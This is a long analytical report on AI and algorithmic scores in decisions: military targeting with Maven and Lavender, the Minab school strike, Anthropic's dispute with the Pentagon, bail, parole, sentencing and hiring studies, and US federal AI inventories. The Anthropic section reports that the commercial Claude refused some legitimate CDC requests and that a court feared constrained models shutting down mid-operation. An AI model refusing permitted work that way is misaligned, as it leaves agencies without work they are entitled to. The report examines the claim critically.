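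*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy in Focus, says that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes. "Supported" may not mean that AI helped find the target, because officers also use Maven as a map and to assign aircraft. According to Newswav's article, the United States may not record whether it used AI in individual strikes, so even the armed forces may not know how many began with a suggestion from the software. Jessica Dorsey, a specialist in international law, told Newswav's reporters that states have a "responsibility to know".

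By July the head of Central Command had reportedly told Washington that his forces had mostly exhausted their target list, but Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers in November. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Although the campaign is good evidence that the United States can now strike targets faster, it only weakly supports the claim that faster strikes win wars.

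### The Minab school strike

AI's part in the strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab on the first day of the war remains unclear. Reported death tolls also differ. O'Connor gives 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Iran said 168 children died. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

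The school was in a building that had once been part of a military complex. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, traces the error to an intelligence record that nobody had properly updated after the site changed. Press reports citing American officials also mention ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target.

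Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Next Web reported in June that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played. His uncertainty is plausible, because Anthropic cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses its model. David Petraeus, a retired general, also believes that a person made the final decision. *Trump Shrugs Off Minab Strike That Killed Over 100 Children* (Zhang, 2026) reports that in July President Trump dismissed evidence of American responsibility as "AI".

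Most of these accounts are compatible. If someone had correctly listed the site as a military compound years earlier and nobody updated the entry, Maven could have recommended it without a software fault, and an officer could then have approved the strike. Larry Lewis, the former adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI could speed up such errors. To judge how much the software mattered, outsiders would need to know what the officer saw and how long the officer had to check it. The Pentagon's unpublished inquiry may include this information.

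### Israel's systems in Gaza

Israel's army has said that it uses AI to suggest targets. In 2023 its former chief of staff, Aviv Kochavi, said that the army used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a new system had produced 100 a day in the 2021 war, half of which the army attacked. In November 2023 the army said that a system called Habsora, or the Gospel, was helping it produce targets quickly.

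A report about a second system, Lavender, is more disputed. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, reported that Lavender rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. The officers said Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. They said that early in the war they spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was male, although the army had found in a sample that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. They also said the army was willing to kill 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on one junior militant.

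The army replied that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that its analysts must examine each target independently.

If the officers' figures were right, checking all 37,000 names would have taken about 206 hours, or five weeks' work for one person, and about 3,700 of the people listed would not have been militants. These were potential targets, so the figures don't show how many people the army attacked or killed by mistake. The army's reply concerns its rules, while the officers described what they did. Outsiders cannot verify the officers' account without the army's records of individual strikes.

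### Drones in Ukraine

In Ukraine, jamming created the demand for automation. Pilots steer small attack drones by video, and a jammer near the target can cut the signal over the last few hundred metres. Terminal guidance software keeps the drone heading for a vehicle the pilot has selected on the screen if the signal fails.

The analyst Kateryna Bondar estimated in 2025 that AI guidance software raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army would need 1.3 drones per hit instead of almost seven, so a guidance module that doubled the price of a drone would still lower the cost per hit. The estimate does not come from a controlled trial, and pilots may save the better drones for easier targets.

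Even so, only a small share of drones had it at first. The company Auterion agreed to supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits by the end of 2025, a year in which the government planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones:

33,000 ÷ 4,500,000 = 0.7%

Ukrainian companies also made guidance modules, so the true share was higher, and it has probably grown since.

The pilot still chooses the target of these drones. Israel's Harpy, a drone from the 1990s, circles over an area and dives at any enemy radar it detects, without a person choosing the target. Radars are easier to identify because they emit a distinctive signal, whereas it is hard to tell a fighter from a farmer on camera. In 2021 a UN panel reported that troops in Libya had faced drones programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, but it offered no proof that any had selected a target on its own.

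People can also choose the wrong target. In Livingstone (2026), *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, a Ukrainian drone developer describes the Minab strike as an example of a familiar danger in semi-autonomous warfare.

### What war changes

On 9 March 2026, nine days into the war and nearly nine years after Maven began, a Pentagon memo made the project a "program of record", which gives it a lasting place in the budget. The deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, wrote that the change would bring "stable funding", according to DefenseScoop, which obtained the memo. The 2027 budget request included $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system. Maven therefore had its largest combat use before it had the status that a major weapon would normally need first.

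Armed forces buy equipment faster in wartime partly because troops can test it in combat. Troops can tell a company within days that a drone no longer works against a new jammer, whereas a peacetime programme office has to guess what troops will need and write it into a specification. Delay is also more dangerous in war, because a commander who waits a year for a more accurate system may lose soldiers in the meantime.

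It also changes which mistakes bring the most blame on those in charge. Parole boards feared blame for releasing dangerous men, but commanders are blamed more at home for missing a missile launcher that then kills their own troops than for hitting the wrong building abroad. That favours software that finds more targets, even if some are wrong. Lewis said that armed forces rarely ask for features that would protect civilians, "so they don't get them". The Foreign Policy in Focus commentary points out that no American rule requires a pause or an independent audit after a strike causes grave civilian harm.

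### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on autonomous weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012, and the Pentagon revised it in 2023. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive doesn't require a person to approve every shot. If a weapon can select and attack targets on its own, senior officials must review it before formal development and again before troops receive it.

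Most of the systems described above fall outside that review. The directive exempts weapons like Phalanx that defend crewed ships and bases under human supervision. A drone with terminal guidance counts as semi-autonomous because its operator chose the target. Maven is not a weapon, although Probasco lists the directive first among the policies that guide the Pentagon's use of AI. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need, when demand for such weapons is likely to be highest.

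The directive may have discouraged some projects, but there would be no public record of a weapon that nobody proposed. Autonomous weapons may also remain rare because it is difficult to recognise targets reliably. The directive does little to slow the use of AI in targeting more broadly, because the systems that spread fastest don't require review under it.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier's contract also limited military use of AI. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic, which makes Claude, to accept "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for either use, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District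 of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services permit "any lawful use".

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. He threatened to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can exclude a firm from defence contracts, or to use emergency powers to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation. The war on Iran began the next day, and Claude was reportedly still in use inside Maven.

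Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged him in two courts, which have reached opposite results. In August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. She noted that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold the designation under the other law. The majority cited the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

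There is limited evidence for that fear. The ban on autonomous warfare was only a contract term, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it. The closest thing to a failure was in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and the military uses a different version. The Pentagon's broader argument, that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations its product may support, does not depend on such a failure.

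On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

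Meanwhile the Pentagon has replaced Claude. It had planned to remove the model by the end of August but took about two months longer because so many systems contained it, according to Jeong (2026) of the Korean news site iNews24, citing the BBC. The Pentagon has expanded its work with OpenAI, Google and xAI instead. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Anthropic, said the department would never again depend on a single model.

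## Do officials follow the systems they are given?

Officers using Maven, judges reading a bail score and recruiters looking at a test result are all formally free to disagree with the software. How often they do so varies widely. The typical Kentucky judge overruled the default attached to the state's bail score about two thirds of the time, according to Stevenson and Doleac (2018). By contrast, the Israeli officers who described Lavender said they approved a name in about 20 seconds, an account the army disputes. To measure reliance, researchers have to compare decisions made with and without a system.

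### The parole board's experiment

One of the earliest such tests took place at the US Board of Parole. The Parole Decision-Making project, led by Don Gottfredson and Leslie Wilkins, first offered the board a seven-factor risk table from California. Board members rejected it because seven factors seemed too few and the table ignored a man's conduct in prison and his plans for release. The researchers then built a 20-factor table using Burgess's method, in which each factor can add one point. It gave a prisoner with 12 points a 72% chance of a favourable outcome after two years.

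From November 1971 to June 1972, the researchers sorted cases into four groups by the last digit of each man's prison number. In some groups, the file given to board members included the table. In some groups, board members had to write down their own estimate of the man's chances.

| What board members received | Cases | Correlation between score and time held | Average further time held |
|---|---|---|---|
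| Table and estimate form | 575 | −0.30 | 9.2 months |
| Estimate form only | 477 | −0.29 | 8.5 months |
| Table only | 173 | −0.35 | 8.5 months |
| Neither | 956 | −0.18 | 7.3 months |

A negative correlation means the board held safer men for less time. The table strengthened that link, but so did the estimate form alone. Much of the effect may therefore have come from making members think about risk, with or without statistics.

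Members who saw the table gave estimates closer to it, with an average gap of 12 percentage points instead of 17. But they were just as pessimistic, putting the average man's chance of success at about 61% with or without the table, which put it at about 70%. They were also more willing to lower an estimate than to raise one. Prisoners with the best scores served about half a month less when members saw the table, and everyone else served longer. The table did not significantly change how closely decisions to grant or refuse parole followed the score, or how often members disagreed about a case.

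The assignment was not perfectly random, because clerical staff failed to prepare 272 cases. The researchers moved these into the group that received neither document after checking that they looked similar. They also warned that members might have changed their behaviour because they knew they were being studied.

### Kentucky's bail scores

Kentucky had used some form of bail score since the 1970s, but judges consulted it inconsistently. In 2011 the state required judges to consult the score and made release without a secured money bond the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Judges could still override the default.

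After the reform, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial rose from 63% to 67%. It would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the default of waiving money bail. Within a couple of years, the release rate had fallen below its pre-reform level. The median judge waived money bail for 37% of these defendants, but some did so for more than 70% and others for almost none. Defendants who had to post bail could still get out by paying, so more were released than had money bail waived.

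The recommendation did change some decisions. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) studies Kentucky, where judges already received risk predictions before June 2011, when a recommendation was added for defendants who scored below a cut-off. If judges had used the system only for information, the recommendation should have changed nothing, but decisions not to require money bail rose by 10 to 15 percentage points for low- and moderate-risk defendants, and by about 50% for those close to the cut-off.

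Albright's explanation is that the recommendation let judges share the blame with the legislature that wrote the default if a released defendant committed a violent crime. The finding is compatible with the small rise in releases, because some people who no longer had to pay would have found the money anyway.

### The same score with different override rates

Suppose, based on the Kentucky figures, that judges deciding alone would release 630 of 1,000 low- and moderate-risk defendants, and the score's recommendation is to release all 1,000. The recommendation can make a difference only in the other 370 cases, so its effect depends on how often judges override it there.

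extra releases = cases in which the judge would have decided otherwise × (1 − override rate in those cases)

| Override rate in the 370 cases | Extra releases | Total released | Overrides as a share of all 1,000 recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 630 | 37% |
| 89% | about 40 | about 670 | 33% |
| 50% | 185 | 815 | 18.5% |
| 10% | 333 | 963 | 3.7% |

The second row roughly matches Kentucky's first result. In the first row, judges agree with 63% of recommendations even though the score has changed no decisions.

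### Virginia's sentencing scores

Virginia's legislature wanted to use a sentencing score to divert the lowest-risk quarter of non-violent offenders from jail or prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compares offenders who fell just below the cut-off for a diversion recommendation with those just above it. The two groups were almost equally risky, so a difference in their sentences would come from the recommendation. Offenders just below the cut-off were six percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

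Even so, judges diverted fewer than half of the people recommended for diversion, and the overall incarceration rate for non-violent offenders did not change. Longer sentences for people with high scores offset shorter ones for people with low scores. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that this reduced reoffending, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

Judges departed from the score partly because it measured only the risk of reoffending, while they also weighed other considerations. Young people reoffend more often, so the score rated them as high-risk, but judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency. Use of the score raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by four percentage points relative to older defendants, and full compliance would have raised it by 15 points. A judge who spares a 20-year-old with a high score may have forecast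 the risk correctly and still chosen leniency. Some of the judges' apparent errors in New York's bail simulation may be choices of this kind, which weakens the inference drawn from it.

Virginia's score for sex offenders only authorised longer sentences for high-risk offenders, yet average sentences fell, the opposite of what its designers intended. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges who wanted to be lenient protection from political attack, much as Albright argues for Kentucky.

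### One score in two states

Researchers have since tested the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial score funded by the Arnold Foundation, in randomised trials. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI and judicial decisions, describes the trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, as the first in the field to test how AI risk assessments affect judicial decisions. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) explains that, over 30 months from 2017, court staff gave the judge the score and its recommendation only if the case number was even. The judge always had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from a defence lawyer about the defendant's job and family.

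Another trial, in four Utah counties, covered 9,855 first arrests. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, report that Utah's judges decided from paper files, with no hearing and no lawyers. The table combines their figures with those for 1,891 Dane County cases in Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*

| | Dane County, Wisconsin | Utah |
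|---|---|---|
| Cases in which the recommendation was release without cash bail | About 64% | About 65% |
| Judges released without cash bail, not seeing the score | 74.8% | 18.3% |
| Judges released without cash bail, seeing the score | 74.4% | 23.6% |
| Decision differed from the recommendation, not seeing the score | 30.1% | 57.7% |
| Decision differed from the recommendation, seeing the score | 24.5% | 51.7% |

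In both Utah and Dane County, the score moved about six decisions in 100 towards its recommendation. This increased releases in Utah, where judges were much harsher than the score. In Dane County, where judges were more lenient, the changes in each direction cancelled out and the share of defendants given cash bail hardly moved.

Agreeing with a score more often is an improvement only if the score is right. In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues counted a decision as an error if the judge released someone who then misbehaved, or set cash bail for someone who would have behaved without it. Court records can't reveal the second kind of error directly, but random assignment offers a way round the problem. With both errors weighted equally:

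errors = cases given cash bail + 2 × released defendants who misbehave − all defendants who would misbehave if released

Nobody knows how many defendants would misbehave if all were released, but random assignment makes that number about the same in both groups, so it cancels out when researchers subtract one group's errors from the other's. Suppose judges set cash bail in 25 of every 100 cases in each group, and that 15 released defendants misbehave in the group with the score and 16 in the group without it. The group with the score then has two fewer errors per 100 cases, because judges set bail for one more defendant who would have misbehaved and one fewer who would not have.

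Ben-Michael and colleagues found that showing judges the score did not significantly change their error rate. Following the recommendation automatically would have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge, mainly because it would have imposed unnecessary cash bail on more people. The judges' frequent overrides therefore don't show that they were ignoring a better forecast.

The results of such trials depend on who takes part. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate judges who respond more or less strongly to scores, and examines how the estimated effect changes. Outside trials, overrides can be far more common than in Dane County. *Judging Risk* reports that a federal judge found that judges in Harris County, Texas, had departed from pretrial staff's release recommendations up to 66% of the time.

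### Overrides that hurt and overrides that helped

Employers can see some of the results of an override, because they learn how long each hire stays. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that recruited for the same kind of low-skilled service job. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire anyone. The data cover 445 managers and about 91,000 people hired after testing began.

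The test was informative. People hired with it stayed longer than those hired before it was introduced. Workers rated green stayed 12 days longer than those rated yellow, who stayed 18 days longer than those rated red. These are meaningful differences in a job that the median worker left after 99 days.

Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired an applicant with a lower rating over one with a higher rating. Managers who made more exceptions hired workers who left sooner, which suggests that exceptions were not always based on something the managers had noticed and the test had missed. The managers did not seem to be accepting shorter stays in return for more productive workers, since exceptions were not associated with higher output at the firms that measured it.

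The firms did not assign managers at random. The data also don't include job offers, so a manager whose applicants rated green all turned down the job would look as if they had ignored the test. Hoffman and colleagues ran further checks for this and concluded that managers often overruled the test because they were biased or mistaken.

Child-welfare call screeners in Allegheny County were less likely to follow a score from the county's new screening tool when the score was wrong, even when ignoring it required a supervisor's approval. A fault in the tool had affected some of the records that fed its scores, often by returning a zero where the file contained an entry. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores that staff should have seen and compared them with the scores on the screen and the screeners' decisions.

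Most of the wrong scores were close to the correct ones, so this was a mild test, and it doesn't mean that screeners caught every error. Screeners also had an advantage that few judges or recruiters have, because they had heard the call and could look up the family's records themselves, including some of the facts that the tool had misread. A recruiter who overrules a test usually relies on an impression from an interview, the kind of evidence that did badly in Meehl's comparisons of experts and formulas.

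### Algorithm aversion and automation bias

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a system's recommendations after seeing it make mistakes, even when it is more accurate than the alternative. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues demonstrated it by asking people to use admissions data to forecast how well MBA students would do. People who had watched a statistical model make forecasts were less willing to rely on it, although its forecasts were more accurate than people's. In later experiments, participants accepted an imperfect model more readily if they could adjust its forecasts.

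Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system even when available information shows it is wrong. It leads to omissions, as when a pilot misses a fault because no warning light came on, and to wrong actions, as when a doctor orders an invasive test because the software suggested it.

De-Arteaga and colleagues reviewed when automation bias and algorithm aversion appear. Studies of automation bias mostly involve diagnosis, such as finding a fault in an aircraft or a disease in a patient, where there is a correct answer that someone could in principle check. Studies of algorithm aversion mostly involve predicting what people will do, where even the best forecasts are often wrong, so users soon see them fail. If this pattern holds, aversion should be more common among judges and recruiters, and automation bias among officers deciding whether an object in an image is a tank.

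Officials also over-rely on systems more when tasks are complex or time is short, and less when they must answer to others. An officer with about a minute for each target can do little to look for contrary evidence. A judge who must face voters has time to think and a strong reason to worry about a release that goes wrong. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a study of judges' bail decisions, raises the concern that a score that misrepresents risk can damage the legitimacy of the official who uses it.

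The time needed to justify an override and the blame if it turns out badly can outweigh both tendencies. In Allegheny County, screeners needed a supervisor's approval to drop a case with one of the highest scores, but not to investigate a case with a low score, so the rule made over-investigation the easier mistake. Kentucky's default made leniency less risky for judges, but their fear of being blamed for releasing someone dangerous often still outweighed its effect.

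Judges in Maryland also tended to accept miscalculated sentencing guideline recommendations that were too lenient for violent offenders and to discount those that were too harsh, according to a study described by De-Arteaga and colleagues. Neither general distrust of the calculations nor general deference to them would explain this pattern.

### When the system writes the reasons

A language model could replace an official, advise one or write drafts for one. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested replacement using the Dane County cases, and found that a language model deciding alone classified defendants less accurately than the judge. The test dates from 2024, so it is weak evidence about current models, and it doesn't show how a judge would have responded to the model's advice.

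Officials are likely to defer more to drafts than to scores because rejecting a draft takes more work. A judge who rejects a bail score only has to tick a different box. Under Nevada's plan for unemployment appeals, a referee who rejects the AI draft may have to spend hours writing the decision from scratch instead of just checking it. The draft also comes with legal reasons, so a referee who disagrees has to find better ones. The parole, bail and sentencing studies tested scores and tables, so they can't show how strong this effect is.

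The effect of chatbots on federal judges is harder to test. Researchers can withhold a printed score from every second case, but they can't easily stop a judge from consulting a chatbot, so the comparison group may be using AI as well.

### What a human reviewer can guarantee

A human reviewer can notice facts the system lacks, as Allegheny's screeners did, and must answer for the result. But review does not ensure that the person has examined the evidence. In Michigan, many fraud findings were wrong even when an employee had played some part in them. Review also does not ensure consistency. Albright found that in Kentucky, Black defendants gained less from the lenient recommendation than white defendants with the same scores, mainly because judges in areas with more Black defendants were less likely to follow it.

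Human review can also prevent a policy from having its intended effect. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, studied a separate Kentucky programme that automatically released people arrested for low-level offences, without bail. The programme cut the hours they spent in detention by 43%. Missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points, and rearrests by a statistically insignificant 0.7 points. Removing the judge's decision reduced detention, which recommendations to judges had mostly failed to do.

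An institution that keeps human review can test whether the review works. It can withhold the system's output in a random share of cases, as Dane County did, to measure how many decisions the output changes. It can also insert a few deliberately wrong recommendations, as long as someone corrects them before they affect anyone. If reviewers approve these as often as the sound ones, they are not checking the recommendations. A fault in Allegheny's system provided such a test by accident.

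## Is AI now entering institutions faster than before?

Few institutions run trials like Dane County's, so evidence on the pace of adoption comes mostly from official lists of AI systems and surveys of users. These show that many more agencies, firms and people have tried AI than had two years ago, but they provide much less information about how many decisions it affects.

### The US federal inventory

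US federal agencies have had to publish regular lists of their uses of AI since a 2020 executive order. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) combines the lists. The combined list for 2025 has 3,611 entries, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*.

Each entry is one purpose for which an agency uses, tests, plans to use or has stopped using AI. A tool that ten people open once a month counts the same as one that handles every claim. The list leaves out the Pentagon, and therefore Maven, as well as state courts and private lenders and employers. Its main overlap with the five fields is in welfare and law enforcement. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts 17 entries from the Social Security Administration that support benefits and services, and 170 from the Justice Department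 that support law enforcement.

### Growth of 105% or 69%

Government Executive reports that the federal inventory of AI uses grew by 105% in 2025, while Brookings reports 69%, because they start from different versions of the 2024 list. OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) lists 1,757 uses at 37 agencies on 17 December 2024, one day after the submission deadline. Other agencies submitted late, and the summary in OMB's *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) is dated 23 January 2025. ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* (2026) puts the fuller 2024 total at about 2,133 uses at 41 agencies.

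The 69% figure is better because its baseline includes the late submissions, but it still overstates the growth in use. NASA's list grew from 18 entries to 425, but a spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency's use of AI had not changed much. NASA had begun to list research projects it had previously left out, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. The Energy Department's list grew by about 330%, to 340 entries. Both agencies had told GAO, Congress's audit office, that a clarified definition of research lowered their totals in 2024, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

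| Basis of comparison | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 2024 count | 1,757 | 3,611 | 105% |
| Fuller 2024 count | 2,133 | 3,611 | 69% |
| Fuller count, without NASA | 2,115 | 3,186 | 51% |
| Fuller count, without NASA or the Energy Department | about 2,036 | 2,846 | about 40% |

NASA alone accounts for 407 of the 1,478 additional entries, more than a quarter. Some of the Energy Department's growth may be real, so the last row is a cautious estimate. Agencies listed 710 uses in 2023, and the total rose by about 1,420 in 2024 and about 1,480 in 2025, so growth accelerated little even with NASA's new entries.

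Another rule had the opposite effect. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies certify that they use common commercial AI products instead of listing each use, unless the use is high-impact. Eric Ueland, a senior OMB official, said that more than three quarters of the main federal agencies had given thousands of employees access to a major chatbot. The inventory therefore contains the least information about the kind of AI that has probably spread fastest.

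Many of the listed systems are not yet in regular use. Brookings found that nearly 60% of the entries with a known status were pilots or had not been deployed, and FedScoop reports that agencies had retired about 9%. That leaves roughly 30% in regular use. The Justice Department is further ahead, with 188 of its 315 uses active.

Generative AI use has also grown fast from a small base. At 11 agencies that GAO examined, generative uses rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. This was nearly half of the increase in all AI uses, which rose from 571 to 1,110. About 61% of the generative uses in 2024 were for internal support, such as improving written communications or summarising reports. Agencies were still planning, buying or building 159 of the 282, so at most 123 had reached testing or operation.

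### What counts as high-impact

Agencies classified 445 of the 3,611 uses as high-impact, which makes them subject to stricter rules. Veterans Affairs has 215 of these, including tools for summarising clinical data and a voice bot for its call centres. In 2024, agencies flagged 351 uses under the older labels "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting". The number rose by 27%, but the share of the inventory fell from 16.5% to 12.3%.

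One reason may be that OMB narrowed its wording in April 2025. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) defined rights-impacting AI as AI whose output is "a principal basis" for a significant decision. But for a list of sensitive purposes, such as hiring, bail and benefits, it presumed that AI was rights-impacting if it would "control or significantly influence" the outcome. The memo that replaced it applied the narrower phrase, "principal basis", to the list of sensitive purposes too.

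Suppose a caseworker decides benefit claims using the claimant's documents, an interview and an AI fraud score that tips the close cases. Under the 2024 memo, the agency would have had to presume that the score was rights-impacting because it significantly influences decisions. Under the 2025 memo, the agency can argue that the presumption does not apply because the documents and interview are the principal basis for the decisions.

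Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two inventories by agency and name. Of the uses that agencies had flagged in 2024, 175 kept a high-impact label and 32 lost it. Nine of those 32 were Justice Department uses in law enforcement. For more than half of the 32, the agency's stated reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Another eight uses gained the label.

The new wording also affected systems that Brookings could not match. Agencies put 110 uses in a new category, "presumed high-impact but determined not high-impact". Adding these to the 445 gives 555, or 15.4% of the inventory, close to the 2024 share.

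Agencies also apply the test inconsistently. Immigration and Customs Enforcement excluded tools that were not the principal basis for a decision, while Customs and Border Protection, part of the same department, labelled tools high-impact even when their output was not the sole basis. Two Justice Department offices disagreed about what appears to be the same tool, PATTERN, which predicts whether federal prisoners will reoffend and has helped determine who is eligible for early release. The Small Business Administration's inspector general called for better classification of high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

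OPM supports the narrower test because it sees an official's independent review as the real basis for the decision. Its chief information officer said that "overly cautious" agencies had been treating any use of AI in hiring as high-impact. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that AI summaries and recommendations about applicants can strongly affect who is hired without being subject to the safeguards, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026).

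OPM's reasoning holds only if officials have time for an independent review. In October 2026 an IT official at the Agriculture Department called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of staff cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). Officials who lack the time may just approve the software's output, and the inventory label will not change unless somebody checks how they work.

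### Safeguards that arrive after the system

OMB requires seven safeguards for high-impact AI:

- testing before deployment
- an impact assessment
- continued monitoring
- training for the people who operate it
- human oversight
- a way to appeal
- a chance for users and the public to comment

Agencies had until April 2026 to document them, and must stop any use that does not comply. Small, temporary pilots are exempt, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in some circumstances.

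Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required information. This does not mean they were unsafe, because Brookings counted a safeguard as missing if the agency described it as "in process", and an agency may have tested a system without recording the test. But agencies had generally deployed these systems before they could show that all the checks were complete.

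None of the FBI's nine high-impact uses had a finished impact assessment, according to Hansen, a reporter at the technology news site MeriTalk. FedScoop reports that several agencies changed their inventories around the April deadline, with some adding detail and some removing the high-impact label. An agency can therefore improve its compliance rate without adding safeguards.

### Britain's register

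Since February 2024, Britain has required central government departments to publish records of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public, or that deal with the public directly. This definition is closer to the older American wording. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported that the register held only 33 records in January 2025.

Many British government bodies were using AI despite the low number of records. A National Audit Office survey of 87 bodies in autumn 2023 found that 37% had deployed AI, typically for one or two purposes, and 70% were testing or planning uses. The fuller American count of uses for 2024 is about 65 times Britain's 33 records, but most of that difference probably reflects what each government asks its agencies to report and whether the agencies comply.

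### Users and hours

Surveys of individuals avoid the problem of official reporting. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that workers spent at most 3.5% of work hours using it. When they repeated the survey in August 2025, about 55% of adults under 65 had used generative AI. On a revised measure, this was ten percentage points more than a year earlier. Workers spent 5.7% of work hours using it, up from 4.1% in November 2024.

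In a 40-hour week, 5.7% is a little over two hours. That average includes workers who never use AI, so regular users spend much longer. Work hours with AI grew by about 39% in nine months, faster than the number of users grew in a year. This growth is better evidence of heavier use than anything in the federal inventory, though it doesn't show how many of those hours went into decisions about other people.

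Bick, Blandin and Deming also compared generative AI with the personal computer. About 20% of American adults used a PC three years after IBM launched its model in 1981, while about 55% used generative AI nearly three years after ChatGPT's release. Use at work, which is more relevant to institutions, spread at about the same pace for both technologies in their early years.

The Knight essay objects that the comparison ignores cost and how intensively people use the technology. IBM's cheapest model cost $1,565 in 1981, more than $5,000 in today's money, while anyone with a phone can try a chatbot for free. Someone who paid that much for a computer probably used it regularly, but a person can count as a chatbot user after asking one question. The essay argues that generative AI may have spread more slowly than the PC when measured by hours of use.

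But AI spreads quickly partly because it is cheap, so adjusting for cost would remove part of the speed that the comparison is meant to measure. Hours of use would be a fairer test, and the rise to 5.7% has weakened the essay's case since it was written.

### The five fields compared

The table lists the dates for the five fields. Widespread use means use by about half of the institutions or people concerned, unless the entry gives another level.

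| Decision | Technically feasible | First use | Widespread use | Present depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parole, with risk scores | 1928, or 1954 if the score must stay current | 1932–33 | Half of US states at some point between 1961 and 2004 | Unknown; at least 12 states have ended parole for new cases |
| Bail, with risk scores | 2018 | 1961 | About a third of US counties, mostly since the 2010s | Scores moved about 6 decisions in 100 in two trials |
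| Court rulings, with generative AI | 2026, for a simple question of law | 2024, in a published US opinion | 62% of federal judges who replied had tried it by December 2025 | 22% used it weekly or daily |
| Consumer credit | No clear date | 1958 | End of the 1970s, among large lenders | High; software settles some small loans alone |
| Mortgages | 2002 at the latest | Mid-1990s | By 2007 | High, though human underwriters still review some loans |
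| Welfare debts and fraud | Never shown for Robodebt or MiDAS | 2013, for MiDAS | Immediate in Michigan, 18 months in Australia | Once total for some decisions; both systems have ended |
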